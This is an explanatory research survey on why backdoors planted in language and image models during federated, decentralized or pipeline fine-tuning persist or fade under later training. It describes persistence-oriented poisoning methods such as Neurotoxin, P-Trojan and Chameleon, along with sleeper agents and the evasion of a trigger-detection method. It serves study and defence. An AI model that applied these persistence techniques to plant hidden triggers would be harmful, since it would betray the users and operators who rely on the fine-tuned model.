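# How long backdoors planted during distributed fine-tuning survive later training

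## How models are fine-tuned jointly, and what a backdoor in them is

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data held by many owners who will not share it. Each owner trains a copy of the model on its own machine and sends the changed copy, but not its data, to a coordinator that merges the copies. Google researchers named the method in 2016 with phones in mind. A keyboard that predicts the next word improves by learning from what people type, which includes passwords. Organisations have the same problem with clinical, financial and legal documents. For language models, federated learning is mostly used for fine-tuning, which means further training a model that has already been trained on a vast body of general text.

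The coordinator never sees the data, so a participant can train its copy of the model on anything it likes. *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues, 2018) showed that even one participant can plant a backdoor this way. A backdoor is a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular feature, called the trigger. Participants may leave while training continues. The backdoor may then fade within a few rounds or last until the finished model reaches its users, depending largely on what happens to the model in between.

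### One round of federated averaging

A model's weights are the numbers, often billions of them, that training adjusts. The procedure that most later work builds on comes from McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, and goes by the name of federated averaging. It proceeds in rounds. The server picks a random subset of the participants and sends each of them the current weights. Each one then trains in the ordinary way on its own data: it takes a small batch of examples, computes the gradient (the direction in which the error changes fastest as the weights change), moves the weights a small step so that the error falls, and repeats, often for several passes over the data. It sends the resulting weights back, and the server averages them, counting participants with more data more heavily:

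$$w_{t+1}=\sum_{k\in S_t}\frac{n_k}{n_{S_t}}\,w^{k}_{t+1},\qquad n_{S_t}=\sum_{k\in S_t}n_k$$

Here $t$ is the number of the round and $S_t$ is the set of participants that the server selected for it. Participant $k$ started from the shared weights $w_t$, trained on its $n_k$ examples and returned $w^{k}_{t+1}$. The total number of examples among the selected participants is $n_{S_t}$, so the shares add up to one, and $w_{t+1}$ is the new shared model. (The original pseudocode runs the sum over all participants, including those who sat the round out. Read literally, that would not give an average.)

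Averaging the weights of two neural networks generally doesn't produce a useful model. McMahan and colleagues averaged two digit recognisers that had started from different random weights and got a bad model. When both had started from the same weights, the average did better than either network alone. Each round of federated averaging starts every participant from the same weights, which is probably why it works as well as it does. Its benefit is that it reduces communication, which matters because phones upload slowly but compute fairly fast. Letting them train longer between exchanges cut the number of rounds by a factor of 10 to 100 compared with exchanging after every step.

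Bagdasaryan and colleagues write the same step as a change to the current model, which is more convenient for thinking about backdoors:

$$G^{t+1}=G^{t}+\frac{\eta}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\left(L_i^{t+1}-G^{t}\right)$$

$G^{t}$ is the shared model at round $t$, $L_i^{t+1}$ is the model that participant $i$ trained from it, $m$ is the number of participants in the round, and $n$ is the number in the whole system. The global learning rate $\eta$ sets how far the server moves the shared model toward the local models. With $\eta=n/m$, the server replaces the shared model with the plain average of the local models.

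Suppose ten participants train in a round, the server takes the plain average, and only one participant moves a certain weight, by 1. The shared weight moves by 0.1. Averaging dilutes a single participant's update unless that participant scales it up to compensate. After the participant leaves, later rounds add other participants' updates to the shared model. The formula has no term that returns the weight to its old value, so the change lasts until updates from honest participants move that weight.

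Many real systems use secure aggregation, a cryptographic technique that lets the server compute the combined update without seeing any single contribution, so the server cannot pick out an unusual one. Participants also keep updating the model while people use it, which gives an attacker more chances to join and honest participants more chances to overwrite the backdoor.

### Without a server, and with the model in pieces

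Every participant in federated averaging has to talk to the server, and on a slow network the server becomes a bottleneck. Lian, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *Can Decentralized Algorithms Outperform Centralized Algorithms?*, analysed a scheme without one. Each participant, or node, keeps its own copy of the model and exchanges it only with its neighbours in a network:

$$x_{t+1,i}=\sum_{j=1}^{n}W_{ij}\,x_{t,j}-\gamma\,\nabla F_i(x_{t,i};\xi_{t,i})$$

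Node $i$ holds weights $x_{t,i}$ at step $t$. $W_{ij}$ is how much node $j$'s copy counts in node $i$'s average. It is zero when the two nodes have no connection, and the values for each node add up to one. The last term is the ordinary training step, where $\xi_{t,i}$ is a random sample of node $i$'s data, $\nabla F_i$ is the gradient of the node's error on that sample and $\gamma$ is the step length. On slow networks, the scheme ran up to ten times faster than well-optimised centralised training.

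*Backdoor Mitigation in Decentralized LLM Fine-Tuning* (Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues, 2026) applies decentralized training to language models, with each node training for a while before it shares. The nodes hold many similar models instead of a single shared one, and a change spreads through them hop by hop. If the nodes form a ring and each averages its own model equally with those of its two neighbours, a change at one node reaches the next at a third of its size and, a round later, the node after that at a ninth. Honest nodes then pass on what they have absorbed, and Biswas and colleagues call them carriers. This makes it less clear what it means for an attacker to "leave", since copies of its work keep circulating among nodes that never trained on a poisoned example.

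Both schemes require every participant to be able to hold the whole model. Pipeline training instead splits the model among the participants. A language model is a stack of layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. Each participant holds a run of consecutive layers, called a stage. *The Life of a Token* (2026) gives the example of a 96-layer model spread over eight processors, with twelve layers on each. The first stage processes the text and sends its output numbers, called activations, to the second, and so on until the last stage produces a prediction. The gradients then pass back through the stages in reverse order, and each participant adjusts its own layers.

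This has worked over the open internet. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) reports a 40-day run in which 330 contributor nodes, mostly consumer graphics cards, trained a model of 8.6 billion parameters split into seven stages, and no contributor ever held the full weights. That run was pretraining, the long first phase on general text. *Backdoor Attacks on Decentralised Post-Training* (Ersoy, Blagoev and colleagues, 2026) studies fine-tuning, using a much smaller model split into four stages, with an attacker holding one of the middle ones. Such an attacker sees only activations and gradients, not the input or output text, so it has less information than a participant in federated averaging.

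An attacker that holds the only copy of a stage has an advantage, because no honest copy dilutes what it does there. *SENTINEL* (2026) points out that the outputs of different stages belong to different layers, so nobody can average them or compare them to find one that disagrees. Agora is a mixed case, because many nodes hold copies of the same stage and those copies are averaged.

### Why participants exchange adapters

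A language model with seven billion weights takes up about 14 gigabytes at two bytes per weight. Sending one copy over a 10-megabit connection takes roughly three hours, and every round requires a transfer in each direction. *A Survey on Federated Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (Wu, Tian and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that about 30% of devices at the edge of the network have less bandwidth than this. In the survey's measurements, fine-tuning every weight of LLaMA2-7B, an open model of this size, took about 52 gigabytes of memory, while the devices it considers have 4 to 12.

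The usual remedy is LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed for fine-tuning in general. It leaves the original weights alone and trains a small addition to them. If $W_0$ is one of the model's weight matrices, with $d$ rows and $k$ columns, the adapted model uses

$$W_0+BA$$

where $B$ has $d$ rows and $r$ columns, $A$ has $r$ rows and $k$ columns, and the rank $r$ is far smaller than $d$ or $k$. $W_0$ stays frozen and training changes only $A$ and $B$, which together form the LoRA adapter. $B$ starts at zero, so at first the adapter does nothing. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 and a rank of 8, the adapter has about 65,000 numbers in place of 16.8 million. With GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter model of 2020, the file that the researchers had to store for each fine-tuned version shrank from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes.

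In joint fine-tuning, every participant starts from the same frozen model and sends only its adapter. This reduces traffic but can also reduce accuracy. *Federated Customization of Large Models* (2026) cites a test on an image model in which another type of adapter cut traffic from 2.56 gigabytes to 7 megabytes while accuracy fell from 92% to 88%, though it also cites a comparison in which LoRA needed 5% of the traffic for similar accuracy. *A Measured Communication-Quality Frontier for Federated LoRA Fine-Tuning with Adaptive Phase-Switching* (Franklin, 2026) finds that communication is still the largest overhead, and reduces it further by freezing one of LoRA's two matrices partway through training. Each participant must also fit the frozen model into memory, which suggests that participants training larger models are more likely to be organisations with servers than people with phones.

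Adapters also change what averaging does. The simplest method averages the $A$ matrices and the $B$ matrices separately, and *CFLoRA* (2026) stresses that this differs from averaging the products $BA$, which are what the model uses. With two participants, the difference is $\tfrac14(B_1-B_2)(A_1-A_2)$. The merged adapter contains cross terms that pair one participant's $B$ with the other's $A$, and neither participant trained those combinations. So a backdoor in full weights survives aggregation as a fainter copy of itself, but this is only roughly true for adapters. A backdoor planted this way is entirely in the adapter, so a defender can remove it by discarding the adapter, though this also loses everything else that the joint training achieved.

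### What counts as a backdoor

Bagdasaryan and colleagues give the harmless example of an image classifier that works normally, except that it labels every car with a racing stripe as a bird. The stripe is the trigger, and the label "bird" is the planted behaviour. The trigger works without anyone altering the picture, because some cars already have stripes. In a language model, the trigger can be a word, a phrase or a condition the text meets, and the planted behaviour can be a fixed sentence, a refusal, or an action when the model operates software.

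A participant can also ruin the shared model's overall performance, for instance by sending noise, so that it mislabels images of every kind. Ersoy and colleagues note that this kind of attack is easy to notice, because the other participants see the model's measured performance drop. A language model that is rude to everybody is easy to notice too. A backdoor can last because it leaves ordinary performance unchanged, which gives honest participants no sign that they need to react.

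A backdoor also differs from an adversarial example, which is an input carefully altered so that an untampered model gets it wrong. The attacker trains a backdoor into the model rather than exploiting a flaw that was already there.

### How researchers measure one

The basic measure is the attack success rate, or ASR, the share of triggered inputs on which the model shows the planted behaviour. Its companion is the false trigger rate, or FTR, the share of clean inputs on which the model does the same thing. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, write them as

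$$\mathrm{ASR}(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathbf{1}[\pi(x\oplus\delta)=a^*]\big],\qquad \mathrm{FTR}(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathbf{1}[\pi(x)=a^*]\big]$$

where $\pi$ is the model, $x$ an ordinary input, $x\oplus\delta$ the same input with the trigger $\delta$ added, and $a^*$ the planted behaviour. The bracket $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ counts 1 when the statement inside is true and 0 when it is false, and $\mathbb{E}_x$ takes the average over inputs. In the car example, ASR is the share of striped cars that come out as birds and FTR the share of plain cars that do. A classifier with 90% on both has no backdoor. It is just bad at cars.

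Interpreting an ASR requires knowing how often the planted behaviour occurs without an attack and how many inputs were tested. In the experiments of Biswas and colleagues, where the planted behaviour is a refusal, models refused about 5% of the time in a run with no attack. In those of Ersoy and colleagues, a model still answered about a fifth of the unsafe prompts after clean fine-tuning, so an ASR of 20% there would be little evidence of a backdoor. Zhan and colleagues test on 100 triggered inputs per setting, and a score of 0 out of 100 is still compatible with a true rate of about 3%.

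Reported success rates also depend on how many responses are drawn for each prompt. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) draw 32 and count a success if any of them contains the planted command. They reason that a model in use meets the trigger many times and the attacker needs it to work only once. That is reasonable, but if each response had an independent 5% chance of misbehaving, the success rate would be 81% by this method, while a paper that scored single responses would report 5% for the same model.

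For survival through further rounds there is the lifespan. Zhang, Panda and colleagues (2022), in *Neurotoxin*, define it as

$$l=\max\{\,t \mid \alpha(\theta_t,\hat{D})>\kappa\,\}$$

with $t$ counting rounds from the first one without the attacker, $\theta_t$ the shared model at that round, $\hat{D}$ a set of triggered inputs paired with the attacker's chosen outputs, $\alpha$ the model's accuracy on that set (in effect the ASR) and $\kappa$ a threshold, which they put at 50%. The formula picks out the last round above the threshold. Their wording describes something slightly different, the first round below it. If the ASR falls once and stays down, the two are one round apart. If it runs 80, 60, 45, 55 and 30% over five rounds, the formula gives 4 and the wording gives 3, and with a longer recovery the gap could be large.

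The 50% threshold is also a convention. A backdoor that works on 40% of triggered inputs has a lifespan of zero by this measure, but it would still worry anyone who depended on the model. Rounds vary too, since one can include ten participants or a hundred, each training briefly or for a long time. Lifespans can therefore be compared well within one experiment but rather poorly across experiments.

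### What happens to the model afterwards

In the simplest case, honest participants keep training the shared model on the same task, with data that contain no trigger, and the server keeps averaging. None of them is trying to remove the backdoor, so if it fades, it does so as a side effect. Lifespan is the natural measure of how fast it fades.

A finished model may also pass to a new owner who fine-tunes it for another purpose. This arrangement is common. Zhan and colleagues mention that Cursor, a programming-tools company, built its Composer 2 model on Kimi K2.5, a model from another developer, though nothing suggests a backdoor in that case. The new owner chooses the data and the method, usually knows little about who trained the model before, and may change the weights far more than a few extra federated rounds would. Counting rounds is less useful here, so researchers report the ASR that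 remains at the end of training.

Safety training aims to make the model helpful, honest and harmless, and its examples can bear directly on what the attacker planted. If a backdoor makes a model answer dangerous requests, training the model to decline such requests works against the planted behaviour, even if no example contains the trigger. The same training would have no particular effect on a backdoor involving striped cars. Safety training does bear directly on the planted behaviour in the sleeper agents of Hubinger and colleagues (2024), which are language models that researchers deliberately trained to misbehave on a trigger to see whether safety training would stop them.

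These situations use the same few training methods. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) shows the model example prompts with the desired responses and makes those responses more probable. Preference training uses pairs of responses to the same prompt, with one marked as better. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common version, raises the probability of the better response relative to the worse one and limits how far the model drifts from a fixed earlier copy used as a reference.

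In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own responses or actions, a reward function scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. For a programming model, the reward can simply be whether the repaired code works. In adversarial training, people or programs search for inputs that make the model misbehave, and the model then trains on those inputs paired with good responses. It is the only one of the four methods that deliberately searches for misbehavior, but the search may not find the backdoor's trigger.

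In practice one developer often runs several of these in a row. Hu and colleagues' pretraining study follows SFT on a mixture that includes safety examples with DPO on safety preferences and then reinforcement learning on command-line tasks, and measures the ASR after every stage. The ASR was low straight after pretraining, because the model had not yet learned the conversational format of the test, and it rose after SFT on clean data. A backdoor can therefore be in the weights when the ASR is low, and training on clean data can make it show up in the test. Similarly, when a backdoor seems to have gone, later training may have erased it, or only suppressed it, so that it stops responding to the trigger and returns after more training.

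Researchers know which trigger to test because they planted it. An owner who receives a model from strangers doesn't know the trigger, and so cannot compute an ASR. Ordinary benchmarks don't expose the backdoor either. In the same study, the largest poisoned models averaged 58.5% on general tests after pretraining, and the clean one averaged 58.3%. Guessing the trigger is nearly hopeless, because a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens (words and pieces of words) allows 2.4 billion two-token phrases. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, recovered part of the trigger from the weights, without running the suspect model, for 14 of 14 ordinary backdoors in two small language models. Khilar then built attacks that reduced the method's success to zero.

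## Theory: why later training erases some backdoors and spares others

Later training data contain no trigger, so no example in them marks the planted response as wrong. In the simplest kind of model this would make a backdoor permanent. A linear classifier multiplies each feature of the input by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose one feature equals 1 when the trigger is present and 0 otherwise. The gradient for its weight is the prediction error times the feature's value. On clean data that value is always 0, so benign training leaves the weight exactly where the attacker put it. (Weight decay, a common setting that shrinks every weight slightly at each step, would still wear it down.)

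Deep networks often lose backdoors under the same conditions. A language model has no weights reserved for the trigger, except the embedding of a rare trigger word. Triggered and clean text pass through the same matrices, so training on clean text also changes the response to triggered text. Each update can weaken the planted response, strengthen it or barely affect it, depending on the update's direction.

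### The effect of one benign step

Zhan and colleagues track a backdoor by its loss, which measures how improbable the planted response is on triggered inputs:

$$\mathcal{L}_{bd}(\theta)=-\mathbb{E}_x\big[\log \pi_\theta(a^*\mid x\oplus\delta)\big]$$

Here $\theta$ denotes the model's weights, and the other symbols are defined as they were for ASR. For a single input, a loss of $L$ means the model assigns the planted response a probability of $e^{-L}$, so a loss of zero corresponds to a probability of 1.

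A step of benign training moves the weights from $\theta$ to $\theta'=\theta-\eta\,G_{cl}$, where $G_{cl}$ is the gradient of the loss on clean data and $\eta$ is now the learning rate of ordinary training. When the weights move only a little, any smooth function of them changes by about its own gradient times the move. Writing $G_{bd}$ for the gradient of the backdoor loss gives

$$\mathcal{L}_{bd}(\theta')\approx\mathcal{L}_{bd}(\theta)+G_{bd}^{\top}(\theta'-\theta)=\mathcal{L}_{bd}(\theta)-\eta\,G_{bd}^{\top}G_{cl}$$

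The inner product $G_{bd}^{\top}G_{cl}$ multiplies the two gradients weight by weight and adds up the results. If it is negative, the gradients are opposed, so the step that improves the model on clean data raises the backdoor loss and the backdoor fades. If it is zero, the gradients are orthogonal and the step leaves the backdoor loss unchanged, at least to this order of approximation. If it is positive, the gradients are aligned, and benign training strengthens the backdoor even though the clean data never contains the trigger.

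In federated averaging, the shared model's backdoor loss changes by roughly the average of the changes each participant's update would cause alone. A participant whose data weaken the backdoor can therefore cancel out the effect of one whose data strengthen it.

Small increases in the backdoor loss add up over many steps. Suppose the loss starts at 0.05, the learning rate is 0.001 and the inner product stays at −2. Each step then adds 0.002 to the loss, which reaches 1.05 after 500 steps. The probability of the planted response falls from 0.95 to 0.35.

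If the planted response is ten tokens long and the model gives each of them a probability of 0.90, the whole response has a probability of about 0.35. A model that always picks the most probable next token will still produce it every time, so the ASR is 100%. Zhan and colleagues test their models with this kind of decoding, so the loss in their experiments can rise a long way before the ASR falls.

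They derive two quantities from the formula. Backdoor strength is how firmly the model holds the planted response before benign training begins, and gradient compatibility is how far the benign gradient points along the gradient of the backdoor loss:

$$S=-\log(\mathcal{L}_{bd}+\epsilon),\qquad C=\frac{G_{bd}^{\top}G_{cl}}{\lVert G_{bd}\rVert}$$

The small constant $\epsilon$ only avoids taking the logarithm of zero. One benign step changes the backdoor loss by about $-\eta\,\lVert G_{bd}\rVert\,C$. Zhan and colleagues measured $C$ in backdoored programming models of three sizes and found values between −0.079 and −0.135, so benign training initially worked against all of these backdoors.

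The logarithm in $S$ matters because a strong backdoor erodes very slowly at first, and the erosion then compounds. The gradient of a log-probability shrinks as the probability approaches 1, roughly in proportion to the loss, so the inner product can't stay fixed as it did in the example above. One of the models had a strength of 10.9, which is a loss of about 0.00002, and a reinforced version had 14.3, or about 0.0000006. If every benign step added a fixed 0.002, that difference would be irrelevant after a single step. If the loss instead grows by a constant percentage per step, it has to grow about 38,000-fold from the first starting point, and 1.1 million-fold from the second, before the probability of the planted response drops to one half. At equal growth rates, the reinforced backdoor lasts about a third longer. This is a simplification, but it makes it plausible that strength matters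 even among backdoors that all work perfectly at the start, as the fine-tuning experiments of Zhan and colleagues suggest.

### Weights that honest participants rarely change

Neurotoxin, the attack Zhang and colleagues built for federated learning, is based on a simple account of how models forget backdoors. They imagine an attacker whose model differs from the shared one in a single weight. After the attacker leaves, honest participants may push that weight back in any round if their own task uses it, so the backdoor's chance of surviving falls with each round. But most of the combined gradient's norm usually lies in a small share of the weights, the "heavy hitters", and a backdoor in the remaining weights is more likely to survive.

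In the orthogonal case, the benign gradient is close to zero wherever the backdoor gradient is large, and vice versa, so every term in their inner product is small.

Two of their measurements fit the account. A small disturbance to the weights raised the backdoor loss less after Neurotoxin than after an ordinary attack. And when the server added a little random noise to every weight, the lifespan of Neurotoxin's backdoor fell by about two fifths and that of the ordinary one by about a quarter. Noise also disturbs the quiet weights, so a backdoor in those weights loses some of its extra protection. Neurotoxin's backdoor still lasted longer than the ordinary one.

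A single weight also shows how gradual forgetting works. Suppose the attack has shifted a weight by $d$ from the value that suits the honest data. Near that value the honest loss is approximately a parabola with some curvature $h$, so its gradient is $hd$, and one step of training shrinks the shift to $(1-\eta h)\,d$. Over a whole round the weight moves back by a fixed fraction $r$ of the remaining distance:

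$$d_t=(1-r)^t\,d_0$$

Half of the shift is gone after about 11 rounds when $r$ is 6%, and after about 69 rounds when $r$ is 1%. If the honest loss does not depend on the weight, the curvature is zero and the shift stays forever, as with the linear classifier.

With many weights, the Hessian, a matrix of second derivatives, takes the place of the curvature $h$. According to *FL-WBC* (2021), a change planted during federated learning survives intact if the Hessian of every honest participant selected afterwards maps the change to zero. In the paper's experiments on small pictures of clothing, multiplying the honest participants' Hessians by the planted change gave nearly zero when the attack was effective. This condition is more general than Neurotoxin's, because a planted change can alter many busy weights and still leave the honest loss unchanged.

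The ASR need not fall in proportion to the shift in the weights. For example, a model might give the planted response to an input as long as the shift stays above some threshold, with the thresholds for different inputs lying between 45% and 55% of the original shift. If the shift shrinks by 6% per round, the ASR is still 100% after nine rounds but zero after thirteen. Someone who stopped measuring at round nine would conclude that the backdoor was not fading, although more than two fifths of the shift had already gone.

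### Training that reinforces the backdoor

Cui, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, offer an explanation that seems opposite to Neurotoxin's. Their attack, P-Trojan, searches for a trigger whose gradients resemble those of a clean task. They argue that the closer the match, the more an owner who trains on clean data will accidentally reinforce the backdoor. This implies that a backdoor should last where benign training is active, rather than where it is absent, as Zhang and colleagues propose.

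Most of the conflict between Neurotoxin and P-Trojan disappears when we compare their effects on the inner product. Neurotoxin brings it close to zero and P-Trojan tries to make it positive. Either is better for the backdoor than the negative values that Zhan and colleagues found in ordinary backdoors. But the same weight can't serve both methods, because a weight that benign training never moves adds nothing to the inner product.

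The two kinds of backdoor should also have different weaknesses. One stored in weights that ordinary training barely changes is vulnerable to anything that does change them, such as noise or a new task whose largest updates fall on different weights. An aligned backdoor depends on later training continuing to move the weights in a direction that preserves it. In one of Cui and colleagues' models, the ASR fell to 67% when later training on mathematics and programming included no data from the task used to align the gradients. It stayed at 100% when they mixed such data back in.

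In *Chameleon*, Dai and Li (2023) distinguish the honest examples that reinforce a backdoor in an image classifier from those that weaken it. Suppose an attacker has taught the shared model to label green cars as dogs. Dai and Li call honest participants' pictures of other cars interferers. These look like the poisoned pictures but are labeled "car", so training on them moves the model back toward labeling green cars as cars. Pictures of dogs are facilitators, because they carry the attacker's target label and training on them reinforces whatever in the model leads to it.

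To test this, Dai and Li planted a backdoor that made the model label certain cars as birds, then removed one kind of picture at a time from the data of the participants who trained afterwards. The backdoor lasted much longer when they removed the other cars and faded sooner when they removed the birds. Removing anything else made little difference. The backdoor also faded faster when the attacker had trained only on poisoned pictures. Dai and Li think this is because the model had never learned to tell those pictures from ordinary cars.

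The benign gradient is an average over examples, so the inner product is too. Facilitators contribute positive terms, interferers negative ones, and unrelated pictures terms near zero. Something similar may happen with text, although it has no fixed set of labels. For example, benign examples in which the model rightly refuses could reinforce a planted refusal.

Dai and Li also claim that the backdoor is eventually forgotten, however strong the attacker. Their experiments don't establish this, and I see nothing in the first-order formula that implies it. If the facilitators outweigh the interferers throughout training, the formula gives no reason to expect the backdoor to fade.

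### Two published bounds and what they cover

Cui and colleagues back P-Trojan with a bound on how much the backdoor loss can rise. If later training moves the weights by a distance of at most $D$, then

$$\mathcal{L}_{bd}(\theta+\Delta\theta)\le\mathcal{L}_{bd}(\theta)+\frac{\beta}{2}D^2-\upsilon\,D\,G\cos\varphi$$

$\varphi$ is the angle between the clean and backdoor gradients, taken at the output of the model's last layer rather than at its weights. $G$ is an upper limit on the length of these gradients, $\upsilon$ converts them into gradients for the weights, and $\beta$ limits the curvature of the loss. The bound assumes that the loss on the clean task does not rise during later training.

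The formula plausibly has alignment helping the backdoor survive and curvature helping to erase it, but the guarantee is narrow. The proof treats all later training as one step along the gradient of the clean target task, so it does not cover a move to a different task. It also assumes that changing the weights affects the last layer the same way for clean and triggered inputs, although a trigger alters what the layers compute. Even with perfect alignment, the bound rules out forgetting only if $D$ is below $2\upsilon G/\beta$, because the curvature term grows with the square of the distance.

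The last step of the proof is also flawed. It replaces the gradients' actual lengths with their upper limit $G$ in a subtracted term, which makes the guaranteed reinforcement too large. A strong backdoor has a tiny gradient and a loss close to zero, so benign training can't lower that loss much.

Their measurements only partly fit the simple version of the theory. In their smallest model, an ordinary backdoor had a gradient cosine of 0.20 with the clean task, and its ASR fell from 100% to 70% during clean fine-tuning. P-Trojan's backdoor had a cosine of 0.60, and its ASR stayed at 100%. The backdoor with the higher cosine survived better, as they predicted. But 0.20 is positive, so by the first-order formula the ordinary backdoor should have become stronger. Perhaps the gradients at the last layer are a poor approximation of those at the weights, or perhaps the gradients changed direction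 during training.

Liang, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *BadCLIP++*, prove a similar bound for models that match images with captions. It covers one step on clean data:

$$\Delta\mathcal{L}_{bd}\le-\eta\,\lVert g_{bd}\rVert\,\lVert g_{ft}\rVert\cos\theta+\tfrac12\,\kappa\,\eta^2\,\lVert g_{ft}\rVert^2$$

Here $g_{bd}$ and $g_{ft}$ are the backdoor and clean gradients at the weights, $\theta$ is now the angle between them, and $\kappa$ bounds the curvature of the backdoor loss along the step. The step must be small enough to stay in a region where the poisoned images and captions still match closely. A separate theorem shows that the gradients are not opposed if the model's representations of triggered images are close enough to those of ordinary images of the target class, relative to the distance between that class and the others. This condition resembles a geometric version of Dai and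 Li's facilitators.

Liang and colleagues measured the angle between the gradients from clean and backdoor batches. For their new attack, the cosine averaged 0.035 and was positive in about 75% of cases. For their earlier attack, BadCLIP, it averaged about zero and was positive in 42%. So the new attack did shift the gradients in the predicted direction, but a cosine of 0.035 is an angle of 88 degrees, which is nearly orthogonal.

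The bound is also too weak to explain the survival they observed. They estimated the greatest curvature at about 160,000. If the two gradients are equally long, the right-hand side is negative only for learning rates below about 0.0000004, and their ordinary fine-tuning test used a rate ten times as high. This comparison is rough because their optimiser rescales each step and few directions have the greatest curvature. Still, the backdoor kept an ASR of 99.99% in conditions where the bound gives no guarantee.

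### Why one step is a poor guide to a thousand

Both bounds apply only near the starting point. During long training, the weights move away from it and both gradients change. A backdoor that starts out aligned can later become opposed, and the starting angle does not predict whether this will happen.

Curvature matters most for strong backdoors, because their gradient is almost zero and so the first-order term nearly vanishes. *On the Implicit Adversariality of Catastrophic Forgetting in Deep Continual Learning* (Peng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studied the same situation without backdoors, training networks on one task and then on another. The first-order formula captured little of the forgetting and sometimes predicted that performance on the first task would improve. With the curvature term added, the predictions matched the forgetting well early in training on the second task.

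More surprisingly, they found that nearly 10% of the new task's update, measured by squared length, fell within the 0.06% of directions to which the old task was most sensitive. One would expect the update to miss these few directions, because two unrelated directions in a space with millions of dimensions are almost always nearly orthogonal. The overlap occurred even when the old task was classifying images and the new one was judging the sentiment of text. They estimated that this overlap made forgetting about a thousand times worse than a random change of the same size would.

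Peng and colleagues trace the effect to training, which leaves a network's weight matrices with only a few strong directions. Signals for the old task and gradients for the new one both pass through these matrices, which confines them to the same small subspace. In their analysis, the effect is minimal in a one-layer network and appears once there are two layers. That would explain why deep networks forget where the linear classifier does not. If the result carries over to backdoors, which they did not test, then unrelated training does more harm to a backdoor than the orthogonal case suggests, and a flatter loss helps protect it. Neurotoxin's flatter loss and BadCLIP++'s maximum curvature, about half that of its predecessor, are consistent with this.

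Decay need not be smooth. Zhan and colleagues saw the ASR rise and fall during supervised fine-tuning. The sign of the inner product can differ from batch to batch, as it did for Liang and colleagues, and in federated learning it can also depend on which participants the server picks. Decay can also stall once a model fits its clean examples well, because their gradient is then small and does little to strengthen or weaken the backdoor. This may be why Zhan and colleagues found that repeating the same examples lowered the ASR little further, while fresh examples lowered it again, though the fresh examples also differed in other ways.

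The effect of reinforcement learning is harder to predict because the benign gradient depends on which of the model's own attempts earn a reward. Zhan and colleagues state that their approximation does not predict this effect. In their experiments, reinforcement learning mostly left the ASR unchanged, perhaps partly because the updates were small. The learning rate was at most a hundredth of that used in supervised fine-tuning, and training ran for 150 steps instead of 3,000. Training that changes the weights so much less has less opportunity to erase a backdoor, whatever the angle between the gradients. Small updates do not explain the few cases in which the ASR rose.

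A backdoor with a high loss may still be only suppressed. Theorists have shown that fine-tuning a linear model can leave parts of an earlier solution unchanged because the new data do not depend on them, and that these leftovers may speed up relearning. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) extends the idea to language models by dividing a model's possible responses into good and bad ones. Later training can restore the total probability of the good responses without restoring the relative probabilities within each group, so two models with the same alignment score can relearn an old behaviour at different speeds. The paper does not analyse backdoors, but the same thing could happen to one. The first-order formula tracks the loss, so it would miss the leftover structure that distinguishes a suppressed backdoor from an erased one.

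## Federated learning simulations: how many rounds a backdoor lasts

Researchers measure how long a backdoor lasts by simulating federated learning, usually on one machine that trains each participant's copy of the model in turn and averages the results. Some participants send poisoned updates for a limited number of rounds, called the attack window. Honest participants then continue training on the same task, while the researchers keep testing the shared model on inputs that contain the trigger. Most of the models are small image classifiers or text models with about 10 million weights. Some backdoors disappear within 25 rounds, while others still work after 900.

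### Simulations from 2018 to 2024

Bagdasaryan and colleagues tested an attack in which one participant plants a backdoor in a single round by scaling up its update so that it survives the averaging. They trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten classes, with 100 participants, ten per round. They also trained a next-word predictor on Reddit posts, with about 83,000 participants, 100 per round. The attack success rate jumped to nearly 100% and then gradually declined over the next 95 rounds. Even one of the weaker word-prediction backdoors worked for more than 20 rounds. The researchers tested each image backdoor on rotated and cropped copies of only three photographs.

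Backdoors triggered by cars in front of a striped wall lasted longer than those triggered by green cars, and unusual trigger phrases lasted longer than common ones. Bagdasaryan and colleagues suspect that honest participants' data contained more examples resembling the green cars and the common phrases, so training on it overwrote those backdoors faster. Dai and Li's later experiments with interferers support this.

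They also planted the same word-prediction backdoor at different points in a run of 10,000 rounds. It soon disappeared if planted in the very early rounds, but after round 1,000, as the model was converging, it tended to last a long time. Early in training, participants' updates all reflect the same common patterns, so they point in similar directions and add up to a large change. Later, each update mostly reflects the quirks of one participant's data, and these largely cancel out in the average. If ten participants all move a weight by 1 in the same direction, the average moves by 1. If each picks a direction at random, the average typically moves by only about 0.3.

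This result comes from one backdoor, but Liu, Zhang and colleagues (*Beyond Traditional Threats*, 2024) also found that planting their backdoor early weakened the attack and shortened its effect on two image tasks. The timing matters for a deployed system because most of a model's lifetime comes after the early phase. In the 10,000-round run, the period that favoured an attacker covered about nine tenths of the training.

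Zhang and colleagues developed Neurotoxin, an attack that avoids the weights that honest participants change most. They studied an attacker who controls one of the ten participants in each of many rounds. Their main test used Reddit posts, 8,000 participants in total and an LSTM, a type of network that reads text one word at a time. The server limited the size of every update. After 40 rounds of an ordinary attack, the attack success rate fell below 50% in 11 rounds and reached zero in 24. With Neurotoxin, it stayed above 50% for 67 rounds and above zero for more than 170.

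Both backdoors lasted longer when the attacker stayed longer, but the ordinary one's lifespan increased more. The table gives their lifespans in rounds, at the 50% threshold, for two of the experiment's three trigger sets.

| Rounds with the attacker | Ordinary attack, first set | Neurotoxin, first set | Ordinary attack, third set | Neurotoxin, third set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 11 | 67 | 18 | 54 |
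| 60 | 18 | 110 | 63 | 147 |
| 80 | 44 | 197 | 124 | 235 |
| 100 | 55 | 235 | 159 | 173 |

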